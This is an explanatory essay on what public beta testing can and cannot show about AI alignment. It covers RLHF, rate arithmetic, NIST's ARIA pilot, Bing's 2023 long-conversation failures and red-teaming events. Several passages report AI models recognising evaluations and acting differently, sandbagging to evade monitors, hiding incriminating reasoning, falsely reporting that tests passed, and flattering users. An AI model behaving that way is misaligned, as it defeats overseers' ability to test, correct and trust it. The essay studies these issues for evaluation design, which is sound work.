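# Public beta testing as a check on aligned AI models: what user feedback can and cannot validate

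## What a public beta is and what it would mean to validate alignment

A public beta of an AI model is a period in which real users use the model for their own purposes while its developer is still testing its behaviour. In a typical case, the developer has finished post-training (the training that follows the first large pass over text and shapes how a model answers and acts), the model has done well in the developer's own tests, and the developer moves two per cent of its users to it. Over the next two weeks, user ratings don't fall and nobody reports anything alarming. What has the developer learned about whether the model behaves as intended?

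Whether a public beta can validate alignment depends largely on what the developer wants to claim and, more fundamentally, on what it means for a model to behave as intended.

### Alignment, and why training does not establish it

An aligned model does what its users and developer intend and stays within the limits they set, including in situations that nobody checked beforehand. Product announcements first used the word in a narrower sense. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described models like GPT-3, the company's large text model of 2020, as not "aligned with their users" because they had learned to predict the next word of internet text rather than to safely carry out the task a user has in mind. Models now also run code and work through long tasks on their own, so the intended behaviour includes keeping to the permissions a user gave and reporting honestly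 on the work. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short in both respects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Post-training aims at good behaviour, but the way it works doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is aligned. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, hired labelers wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The labelers then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a labeler would prefer. It then adjusted the language model until its outputs scored well with the reward model.

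This process rewards outputs that a labeler, or a statistical model of a labeler, would approve of. Approval and good behaviour mostly coincide, but when they differ, training favours approval. OpenAI (2022) reported a mild case when it launched ChatGPT, which was trained by nearly the same process. The chatbot was too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that reinforcement learning, the stage that uses the reward model, had "no source of truth" for factual answers.

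Labelers rank outputs for a finite set of prompts, and their rankings do not determine what the model will do with a request unlike any of them. They also don't represent everyone's preferences. OpenAI checked this by bringing in labelers who had produced none of the training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate as the original group. That is decent evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of a few contractors. As OpenAI acknowledged, it is not evidence about inputs on which people disagree.

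Good test results help, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship of November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. He infers that future models in the line will always know when they are being tested. The quoted finding does not support a claim that strong, but it does weaken any argument that a model will behave well in use because it behaved well in tests. Much of the appeal of a beta is that its conversations come from real users rather than test authors.

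### The forms of live testing

Developers expose unfinished models to real work in several ways, and the differences bear on what each can show.

| Form | Who takes part | Who knows the model is on trial | What the developer can usually record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff use | Employees doing their own work | Everyone involved | Nearly everything, including the model's actions and visible reasoning |
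| Invited testers | Partners or customers the developer picks | Everyone involved | Usage records and detailed reports |
| Opt-in preview | Anyone who chooses to switch it on | Users who notice the label | Ratings, complaints, and conversations where the user's settings allow |
| Unannounced A/B test | A random share of users | The developer only | Differences between two groups in ratings and usage |
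| General release with monitoring | All users | Few users think of it as a trial | Automated flags across some or all of the traffic |

Staff use has become a formal stage of testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes, for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later release, has a separate chapter on internal deployment. Employees are excellent at reporting failures because they can describe them in technical detail and provide the logs. But they use the model for an AI company's work, and a model that behaves well on that work may still give bad advice to a frightened teenager.

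An invitation list brings in other kinds of work, but the developer may choose people for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. An opt-in preview attracts enthusiasts. The A/B test, which assigns the new version at random, is the only form in the table with a built-in fair comparison. The two groups differ only by chance, so a gap in their ratings larger than chance would produce comes from the model. But the test still compares only ratings, and users can approve of a model that experts have doubts about, as happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

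Testing can continue after general release. OpenAI runs automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour on all external traffic in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Although OpenAI calls this a release and users are unlikely to think of themselves as testers, the company monitors these sessions more closely than most past betas were monitored.

### From private betas to "limited previews"

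OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outsiders in June 2020 through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive text back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the offer as a free, two-month private beta. OpenAI (2020) gave two reasons for releasing the model this way, and developers still give them today. It could not anticipate every consequence of the technology, and a company can restrict or cut off access to an API but cannot recall a model it has published for download. OpenAI also reviewed each customer's application before letting it go live.

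The private beta ran longer than its planned two months. By OpenAI's count, the model was already producing 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 apps before the company let any developer in a supported country sign up. OpenAI credited "safety progress" for that change, VentureBeat reported.

OpenAI corrected its view of GPT-3's risks after people began using the model. The company had built its rules and detection systems around political disinformation and malicious code. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's outputs because it thought long misleading articles were the main danger. A pilot with longer outputs indicated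 that the caps had little effect on policy violations. No benchmark then in use would have revealed either the wider range of misuse or the caps' small effect, and the company said that existing benchmarks often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice.

InstructGPT spent more than a year in beta before OpenAI made it the default in January 2022. OpenAI also used the beta to collect training data, removing personal details from prompts that users typed into an early version and adding them to the training data for the next. Jan Leike of OpenAI told Fortune (2022) that beta customers and human reviewers much preferred the new model's responses, which is unsurprising because OpenAI had fitted the model to requests like theirs. But InstructGPT did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on OpenAI's own checks for sexual or violent content, denigration of protected groups and encouragement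 of abuse, though the rates were low for both. OpenAI called the new models "far from fully aligned or fully safe" in the announcement that made them the default.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022 as a free "research preview" open to the general public. OpenAI asked for feedback on problems it was "not already aware of" and, in particular, on harmful outputs in ordinary, non-adversarial use. It put a feedback form in the interface and ran a contest with a prize of up to $500 in API credit.

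The meanings of the labels have since changed, and by late 2026 it is hard to tell from them whether a test is under way. In October 2024 Google's *Experimental models* page offered such models in "Preview", meaning they were not for production use. Two years later Google tells developers that a preview model "may be used for production", usually bills for it, and promises at least two weeks' notice before retiring it. Google now uses a separate "experimental" label for models released to gather feedback. In October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro still had "preview" in its identifier, while Google listed Gemini 4 Argon, a generation newer, as stable. Google also applies the preview label to agents, including one that runs code, manages files and browses the web inside an isolated machine.

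OpenAI's usage is no more consistent. In June 2026, it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners as a "limited preview". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company did this at the US government's request and would keep testing in the meantime. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers and planned to extend access over the following weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* called this a release.

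A developer may restrict access to limit who could misuse a model, rather than to test the model's behaviour. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its verification, while Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Someone judging a developer's claim should therefore ask what the developer was watching for during the restricted period, and what finding would have made it stop.

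### What developers use a beta for

The oldest use of a beta is to find failures that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited staff use of a model for long-running tasks exposed failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and strengthened its monitoring before it restored limited use. Testers do not need to be typical users to find such failures. Unusual users with unusual tasks are an advantage, as is an easy way to submit the whole conversation.

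Measuring how often a known failure occurs requires nearly the opposite design from discovering new ones. The developer has to define the failure in advance, hold the model fixed, sample conversations that resemble the use it wants to generalise to, and give the same instructions to every grader, whether a person or another model. Patching the model every other day works well for discovery but makes measurement unreliable, because the failure count combines results from several versions of the model. Many complaints may reveal a new problem without showing how often it occurs.

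The remaining use of a beta is to support a decision to release the model, as one piece of evidence in what safety engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A successful beta is at best one premise in such an argument. The developer must also name the context and say what "acceptably" means. A beta among programmers provides little evidence that a model is safe in a context that includes children or hospital staff.

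### Three kinds of claim

Different claims about a model's behaviour require different evidence, and much confusion about betas comes from using evidence for one kind of claim to support another.

An existence claim is a claim that a particular failure exists. One authentic record is enough to establish it, whatever the size of the beta and however unusual the user, provided the developer can rule out a forgery or a misreading. Live use is very good at producing such records. It cannot show that a failure doesn't exist, because the conditions that trigger the failure may not have arisen during, say, a two-week beta.

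A rate claim is a claim that a failure is rarer than a stated rate. Supporting it requires a count of failures, a count of the conversations or messages in which they could have occurred, and some confidence that the counting method catches most failures. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 contains forecasts of this kind. The company took past conversations with the previous model, from users who allow such use of their data, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and graded the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the new model's conversation turns would violate its harassment policy.

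Suppose failures occur at that rate, independently from one turn to the next. A beta of 10,000 turns would then contain 0.86 failures on average, and about 42 per cent of such betas would contain none. A beta of 100,000 turns would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing none, so a developer that graded every turn and found no failures could fairly conclude that the true rate was lower. But the developer in the opening example graded nothing and waited for users to report failures. If users report one failure in a hundred, a number chosen only for illustration, even the larger beta would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing no reports.

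A generalisation claim has the form "the model would not do this even in situations not yet seen". This is what people usually mean when they call a model aligned, and it is the claim that a public beta supports least. Conversations without failures are evidence about new ones only to the extent that the new ones resemble them. Longer tasks, new tools, a user with unusual motives or a model that can tell a trial from real use all reduce that resemblance, and more weeks of the same traffic will not restore it. OpenAI's staff found failures when they gave a model longer tasks than its tests had covered.

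Evidence for a generalisation claim has to come at least partly from outside the beta, either from specialists who construct rare situations on purpose or from some understanding of why the model acts as it does. The second source is currently unreliable. When OpenAI's researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. They also found it less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information into its visible reasoning. OpenAI pointed out that the evidence came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. It still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's visible reasoning.

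## Which claims users can test and which need experts

A few thousand ordinary users can test the claim that a chatbot rarely refuses harmless requests better than a panel of specialists can. People make such requests every day, they can see when the chatbot refuses to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and one refusal does little harm. Experts are needed to test the claim that the chatbot won't help anyone make a nerve agent, because almost no user will ask, a user who gets an answer probably can't tell whether it would work, and even one correct answer to the wrong person would be unacceptable.

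The same three checks apply to any property. If users can't see a failure, somebody else has to read the conversations or the logs. If ordinary use doesn't trigger it, somebody has to construct a situation that does. If even one occurrence is intolerable, the testing has to happen before the public gets access.

### Matching properties to tests

Public beta testing is best suited to finding needless refusals, because users notice them and complain. Refusals that might be justified are harder to judge. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller may call a refusal needless when a crisis counsellor would not. Experts have to decide when the model should refuse, but once they have, live use shows how often it refuses or answers when it shouldn't.

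AI models often make up facts in ordinary use, but users often miss these errors because they mostly ask about things they don't know. A traveller may not learn that a museum doesn't exist until they reach the address. Live conversations are still useful for finding such errors if the developer pays someone to check the answers against reference works. The subject matters as much as the error rate, because a rate that is tolerable for opening hours is unacceptable for drug interactions.

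Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Users see the whole answer but may like it, so their ratings can be misleading. A single user doesn't see how the model would answer someone with a different opinion, but a specialist can test this by asking the same question twice, changing only the opinion the supposed user expresses, and checking whether the answer follows it.

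A model that can run code may report that all the tests passed when it never ran them. The user reads the report but often can't see whether the tests ran. The developer can compare the model's claim with the tool's log, which is a better check than a user's or an expert's judgment. Live use provides a wide range of tasks for this comparison.

Testing whether a model can help with weapons requires experts at every step. Scale AI, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, built a chemistry test called DualChem with a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards. Experts curated its 600 questions on dual-use chemistry, which has both harmless and harmful uses, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the roughly 30 models Scale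 tested generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Beta users couldn't have produced the accuracy figures, because scoring the answers requires knowing the right ones. But a good score on written questions doesn't establish that a model could guide a novice through the laboratory work.

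Beta testing is least able to detect a model that secretly pursues other goals while appearing helpful. Its conversations would look fine to users, and ordinary use might never give it an opportunity to act on those goals.

| Property | Can a user see the failure? | Does ordinary use trigger it? | Is one occurrence tolerable? | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | Yes, except in borderline cases | Often | Usually | Live use, with an expert rule for borderline cases |
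| Invented facts | Only if the user knows or checks the subject | Often | Depends on the subject | Live conversations that someone fact-checks |
| Sycophancy | Users see the answer but may not see a fault | Often | Usually, though not in a crisis | Paired expert prompts, then graded live conversations |
| False reports of what a tool did | Rarely without the logs | Yes, in tasks with tools | Depends on what the tool can change | Tool logs from live use and from set tasks |
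| Help with weapons | Hardly ever | Very rarely | No | Expert tests before release |
| Hidden pursuit of other goals | No | Perhaps never | No | Constructed situations and study of the model itself, both with serious limits |

### Live use and expert testing compared

Live use is clearly more realistic than written tests, because users bring their own purposes, spelling mistakes and bad moods, which test writers imitate poorly. It also covers a far wider range of requests, but most of the traffic is common ones. Ten million conversations may include many requests for cover letters and none for help culturing a pathogen. Experts cover a much narrower range, but they can choose to test the rare requests.

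Expert testers also find problems that nobody had listed in advance. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who found that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail, and OpenAI recruits outside specialists to do it. The paper acknowledges that only testing after release covers the complete product, including the systems that detect abuse and enforce the rules, and by then users already have the model.

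For severe failures, testing before release matters more than testing under realistic conditions. Experts can test an unreleased model in a closed setting and request versions that ordinary users will never have access to. By May 2026 the NIST centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing such a version shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed, while a beta with safeguards on mainly shows how they handle ordinary requests.

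Experts can also repeat their tests by giving the same prompts to each new version, whereas a user's bad conversation may never recur. Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI security incidents raised a similar problem. Investigators struggle to reproduce what happened because an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. But automated benchmarks, the most repeatable tests, have a narrow range. Draft NIST guidance, which Smith (2026) summarised in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, recommends them for structured, verifiable and stable tasks. It rates them as less effective for subjective tasks and for those that involve a person, which make up much of what people use chatbots for.

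Any test also needs ground truth, a dependable way to decide whether an answer was good. Training in the subject helps. In one example from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), four lay annotators gave one reply four different labels, including "Validating Emotions" and "Dismissing Emotions". No two experts contradicted each other in that way about the conversations in question. But experts can also disagree. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) measured agreement between experts on emotional-support replies with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.80 for whether a reply soothed the user, but 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64) for "Endorse", the label that seems closest to sycophancy. Developers who ask experts whether a reply is flattering may therefore get conflicting answers.

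In live use, users contribute their time for free, but the developer still pays to grade the conversations, and users suffer the consequences when something goes wrong. Expert work costs more per conversation, and the developer spends most of that money before getting the first result.

### The ARIA 0.1 pilot

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme is the most direct public comparison of these methods. It put the same applications through scripted tests, deliberate attacks and everyday tasks. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1 (Amironesei, Godil et al., *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, NIST AI 700-2, November 2025).

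NIST's pilot had three scenarios that used harmless subjects to stand in for dangerous ones. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without revealing anything past a certain episode. According to *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), the spoilers stood for information such as how to obtain dangerous biological materials. Meal Planner tested whether an application adapted to different people's diets and allergies, as a proxy for whether it would perform worse for some groups. Pathfinder tested whether a travel planner confidently stated falsehoods.

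Each application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST gave it a short list of fixed prompts, with eight for meals, five for travel and three for television. One was a request for instructions on making hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". In red teaming, people tried to break the application's rules. In field testing, people used it for an everyday task and then filled in a questionnaire. Field testers chose their own meals and trips, but NIST set the type of task, so field testing was more realistic than scripted prompts but less realistic than a public beta.

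*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for three of the applications, based on the perceptions of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers and on expert annotation of 196 sessions. The pilot as a whole had 508 annotated dialogues, seven annotators and 1,582 annotations, according to the report itself (NIST, 2025). The figure of 196 probably covers only those three applications.

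NIST converted every questionnaire answer and expert label to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. It summarised the answers to each question, then produced one figure for all the expert labels and another for all the tester answers. For red teaming and field testing, it averaged the two figures to get each level's score. Model testing had only expert labels, because an engineer ran the scripts. The overall score was the highest of the three level scores, so a good result at one level couldn't cancel a bad one at another.

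| Score out of 10 (higher is riskier) | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, experts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, experts | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, experts | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each column covers a different application and task, so NIST warns against comparing columns. The worst (highest) score came from red teaming for the travel planner, field testing for the TV guide and model testing for the meal planner. A developer that had run only one of these three kinds of test would have missed the worst score for two of the applications.

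The results for the TV guide show what users can and can't judge. Field testers gave it a middling 5.00 for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. Their answers about whether it had revealed spoilers produced a score of 0.0, the best possible, but experts who labelled field sessions scored rule violations at 3.26. The scores probably differ because someone who hasn't watched the series can't recognise a spoiler. Part of the gap may also exist because NIST counted it as a violation when an application withheld information it was allowed to give.

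The meal planner had the widest gap between scores, with 6.30 from experts in model testing and 2.03 from field testers. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons: users may have missed problems that experts spotted, the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or the scripted prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The detailed scores suggest that the first is not the main reason. Experts gave the scripted sessions 9.00 and the field sessions 1.88 on general functionality, and 7.00 and 2.92 on response quality. Because experts judged both sets, most of the difference must come from the conversations. The scripted test may still have identified a real risk, since a bad answer to one of the few people who ask for the rawest possible hamburger could put that person in hospital.

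The expert labels were not fully reliable either. In the annotations that NIST calls non-calibrated, experts recorded 185 rule violations and 445 cases without one, and could not decide in another 111. In the calibrated set, they recorded 49 violations and 218 cases without one. Violations made up 29 per cent of the yes-or-no answers in the first set and 18 per cent in the second. Different dialogues may account for some of that gap, but a developer reporting a failure rate should know how much it depends on the labelling.

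With only 19 field testers, the pilot was too small to answer several questions that NIST had hoped to explore, including whether exposure to good or bad content differed between demographic groups. It was also too small to establish how often a rare failure occurs. The meal planner's high model-testing scores came from small samples, and the published scores carry no margins of error, so Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the models. Schwartz and colleagues also barred participants from advertising their part in the pilot or making performance claims from it. In September 2026 NIST followed up with a manual for planning evaluations of this type.

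### Bing's long conversations, February 2023

Microsoft's Bing preview is the best-known case of the public finding problems that a company's own tests had missed. In February 2023 Microsoft announced a version of Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology and admitted users from a waiting list. The company had already done safety work. At the launch Sarah Bird, who helped lead its responsible AI efforts, described a new way of using generative tools to identify risks and train the chatbot's responses, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*.

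Within days, users were posting conversations in which the Bing chatbot behaved badly. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reports that the chatbot told a user it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* describes the chatbot angrily ending sessions when users questioned its answers, and claiming to be sentient.

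Microsoft traced much of this to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering. To explain the rest, it also said the model sometimes took on the questioner's tone, though this took a lot of prompting, according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft also admitted it had not fully foreseen people using a search tool for social entertainment.

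That admission matters most for test design, because a team that imagines people looking up train times has no particular reason to argue with the chatbot for two hours. Microsoft then capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. In a public preview, 1 per cent is still many conversations. The failure was also easy to see and fairly harmless in most cases, so a beta could catch it. If long sessions had instead made the chatbot slightly worse at noticing suicidal users, the same users might have reported nothing.

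### Public red-teaming events

Some organisers try to combine the variety of the public with the focus of an expert test by opening enrolment to the public and asking participants to attack a model. The red-teaming part of ARIA 0.1 was open to any US resident aged 18 or over, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers specifically invited AI researchers, cybersecurity professionals, lawyers and others with relevant expertise, so the group was probably more expert than the general public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes this event and two later ones. In October 2024 a smaller group attacked office software at a security conference. Later that year Singapore's media regulator ran an exercise on cultural and linguistic bias that covered nine countries and languages.

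The case for these events is that company testers usually work from the company's own list of harms, know too much about the product and come from too few backgrounds. A person from Jakarta may recognise an insult that a team in San Francisco would read as a compliment. Singapore's event also produced material for new benchmarks, which could remain useful after the event ended.

The ARIA scores give a rough idea of how much deliberate attacks added. Experts rated rule violations by the TV guide at 5.40 in red-teaming sessions and 3.26 in field sessions. The figures were 4.24 and 2.50 for the meal planner, and 3.87 and 3.42 for the travel planner. People who tried to make the applications break their rules apparently drew out more violations than people who used them normally, though not many more from the travel planner. The scores don't show how much of the difference came from the attackers'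 expertise, and the samples are small enough that chance could account for some of it.

The attackers reported how many of their attacks had worked and whether the violations had been obvious, but trained assessors judged the results. This division of work is sensible because a person can think of an attack without being able to grade the answer, but it means the events don't remove the need for experts. For the October conference, the organisers picked their team from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA event, which made the team even less like the general public.

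Critics doubt how much any red teaming proves. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on its scope, structure or criteria for success, and argued that using it to answer every regulatory worry comes close to "security theater". Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that most exercises look for flaws in a single model and neglect the surrounding product and its users. Both criticisms also apply to public events. These events can show that particular failures are possible, and a good one will find many, but the number of successful attacks doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because participants are trying to make it fail.

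### When stakes, access or oversight change

A model may behave well in ordinary conversations but badly in situations that never arise in them, such as when it has access to a company's payment system, can finish a task only by breaking a rule, or has reason to conclude that nobody will read the logs. Suppose two models behave identically throughout a beta, but only one would also behave well with access to the payment system. The beta's records are equally likely whichever model the developer has, so they are no evidence of which one it is.

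A beta test provides little evidence about misbehaviour that users could encounter but rarely would. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves only in a situation that arises in one conversation in ten million, and always does so visibly. A million conversations without visible misbehaviour would then lower the odds that the developer has the misaligned model by slightly less than 10 per cent. If the misbehaviour is hard to see, they would lower the odds by less.

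Even a very large public beta is unlikely to create every situation that matters, because the developer controls the stakes, the model's access and the level of oversight more than users do. During a beta, the developer typically limits the model's tools and watches it closely. After a successful beta, the developer grants the model more permissions and monitors it less, so the evidence from the beta no longer applies to the new conditions.

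In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some models changed their behaviour depending on cues about whether anyone was watching or whether their developer planned to replace them. Most of the test scenarios were artificial, so the studies show that behaviour can depend on such cues but not how often it does in actual use.

Clean results from expert tests have largely the same weakness as clean results from users. Experts can build only situations they have thought of, nothing real is at stake in a simulated payment system, and the model may recognise the test. Suppose a badly behaved model has an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising each test, and behaves well only when it does. It would pass 20 tests in a row about 12 per cent of the time, so 20 clean results would be fairly good evidence that a model is not badly behaved in this way. But if some feature of the format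 reveals that it is a test, the model may recognise all 20, and another 200 in the same format would add no evidence.

Experts keep an advantage over users when a test finds bad behaviour. They can create the decisive situation in every trial instead of waiting for it to occur once in ten million conversations. They can also switch the apparent monitoring on and off, with everything else held fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the developer has learned something that no amount of ordinary traffic would have revealed. If the behaviour stays the same, the developer still can't assume the same result for a model with more access and less supervision, and should treat each new permission as an untested condition.

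## Who the testers are and how much use is needed

A failure rate measured in a beta applies to the public only if the testers resemble the public in the ways that affect that rate. If they don't, the measured rate has sampling bias, and adding more testers of the same kind won't correct it. Even with representative testers, a beta can have too few conversations for a rare failure to show up.

### How people end up in a beta

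The developer decides whom to invite, only some of those people accept and keep using the model, and they use it only for some purposes. Any of these steps can remove the users whose conversations would have gone wrong. For example, someone who turns to the model in a mental-health crisis probably didn't join a preview programme beforehand.

Inviting a product's users at random deals only with the first step, and the sample still consists of people who chose the product. Anthropic (2026) sent a survey to a random sample of its users for the June edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models. Some people didn't answer, and Anthropic dropped respondents with fewer than five recent sessions, which left about 9,700. Roughly 30 per cent of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US workers. Those occupations account for a similar share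 of Claude's use, so most of the gap probably arose before Anthropic sent any invitations.

People who stay also differ from people who leave. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The long-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, by Claude's own assessment. Among people doing the same narrow task, the gap was about 3 points. Long-standing users may have learned to write better requests, or the people who got poor results may have given up, but Anthropic had no data on those who left. Either way, a beta among long-standing users will probably make the model look better than a newcomer would find it. The same can happen within a single beta, because the second week's ratings come from people who didn't quit in the first.

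A beta test's overall result depends on what testers use the model for, even if the model treats everyone alike. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to judge from a user's next message whether the last answer had satisfied them. For self-expression, which includes small talk and role play, messages showing satisfaction outnumbered those showing dissatisfaction by more than seven to one. The ratio was 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for images and other media. The same model could therefore score worse in a beta test full of programmers than in one full of people chatting.

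### How early users differ from later ones

ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a user base that changed after launch. In the first few months, about 80 per cent of active users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025 that share had fallen to 48 per cent. Over the year to June 2025, messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent of the total. Chatterji and colleagues found that most of this rise came from existing users changing what they did, rather than from new users. Even a representative panel recruited in 2024 would therefore have changed its habits within a year.

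Among adults who gave their age, about 46 per cent of messages came from people aged 18 to 25. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users under 35 still sent the most messages in the first quarter of 2026, but that older users were gaining share. People of different ages also use the model for different things. About 23 per cent of messages from adults under 26 concerned work, and this share rose with age until it dropped to 16 per cent for people aged 66 and over.

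Language may matter even more for testing, because a model can behave well in English and badly in Burmese. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that by June 2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. In Asian and African countries, users wrote in English far more often than the local population's languages would suggest, especially where models handled the local languages poorly. Early traffic from those countries is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in the languages that people will switch to once it handles them better.

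The same study found that schoolwork was the main use for most users in two-thirds of countries. Schoolwork was more common in poorer countries, while leisure use rose with national income. A developer that tests in rich countries first will see relatively little schoolwork.

There is less public evidence about how paying users differ. Most of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users pay nothing, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*, so a preview limited to subscribers leaves out the majority. Subscribers also choose different models for different tasks. On paid Claude accounts, people picked Opus, the strongest class of model available, for 55 per cent of computing tasks but 45 per cent of educational ones, according to Anthropic's March figures. A new model that users have to select from a menu will get a different mix of work than it would as the default.

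Whether a sample is representative depends on the population it is meant to represent. The participants in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of chatbot conversations, were mostly between 18 and 34 and had at least a bachelor's degree. *ThoughtTrace* calls them representative because frequent AI users have a similar profile. *From Information to Delegation* (2026), which used the chat histories of 6,304 paid volunteers in the United States and India, likewise argues that active chatbot users are a fairer comparison than the general population. That standard is reasonable for research on current users, but poor for a developer about to put its model in a messaging app that older people also use.

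Even very large datasets have gaps that matter for safety. Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations, but they excluded users who said they were under 18, logged-out users, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and deleted conversations. These exclusions protected privacy and made sense for a study of economic use. But minors are one of the groups a safety test most needs to cover, and people may be more likely to delete conversations about something painful or embarrassing.

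### Opt-in testers and random assignment

If users who opt in to a new version rate it differently from those who keep the old one, the developer can't tell whether the model or the users caused the gap. Random assignment in an A/B test removes this problem because it balances the two groups even on characteristics nobody recorded.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the people who took part. Whether the result applies to anyone else depends on how the developer chose the participants. If it assigns versions at random among volunteers, it learns which version works better for volunteers. The two per cent of users in the opening example would be more representative if the developer drew them at random from all its users instead of asking people to sign up.

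The comparison also stays fair only while both groups remain complete. If the people the new version serves worst stop using it, the average rating among those who remain will rise, and the new version may look better than the old one. The developer should count departures from each group and, where possible, compare outcomes for everyone it assigned, including those who left.

Neither group includes future users, and even the people who took part may later use the model in new ways. OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users were sending 50 per cent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first weeks. A new feature can change what people do much faster. Messages about images and other media grew from 2 to just over 7 per cent of ChatGPT use in a year, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation tools.

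A two-week test will also miss slow effects. Someone may take months to start relying on a chatbot instead of their friends, and a student whose essays improve with a chatbot's help may not find out until the exam that their own writing has got worse. Random assignment would reveal such effects if the developer kept the groups separate for long enough and measured the right outcome, but developers rarely want to hold back a new version for that long.

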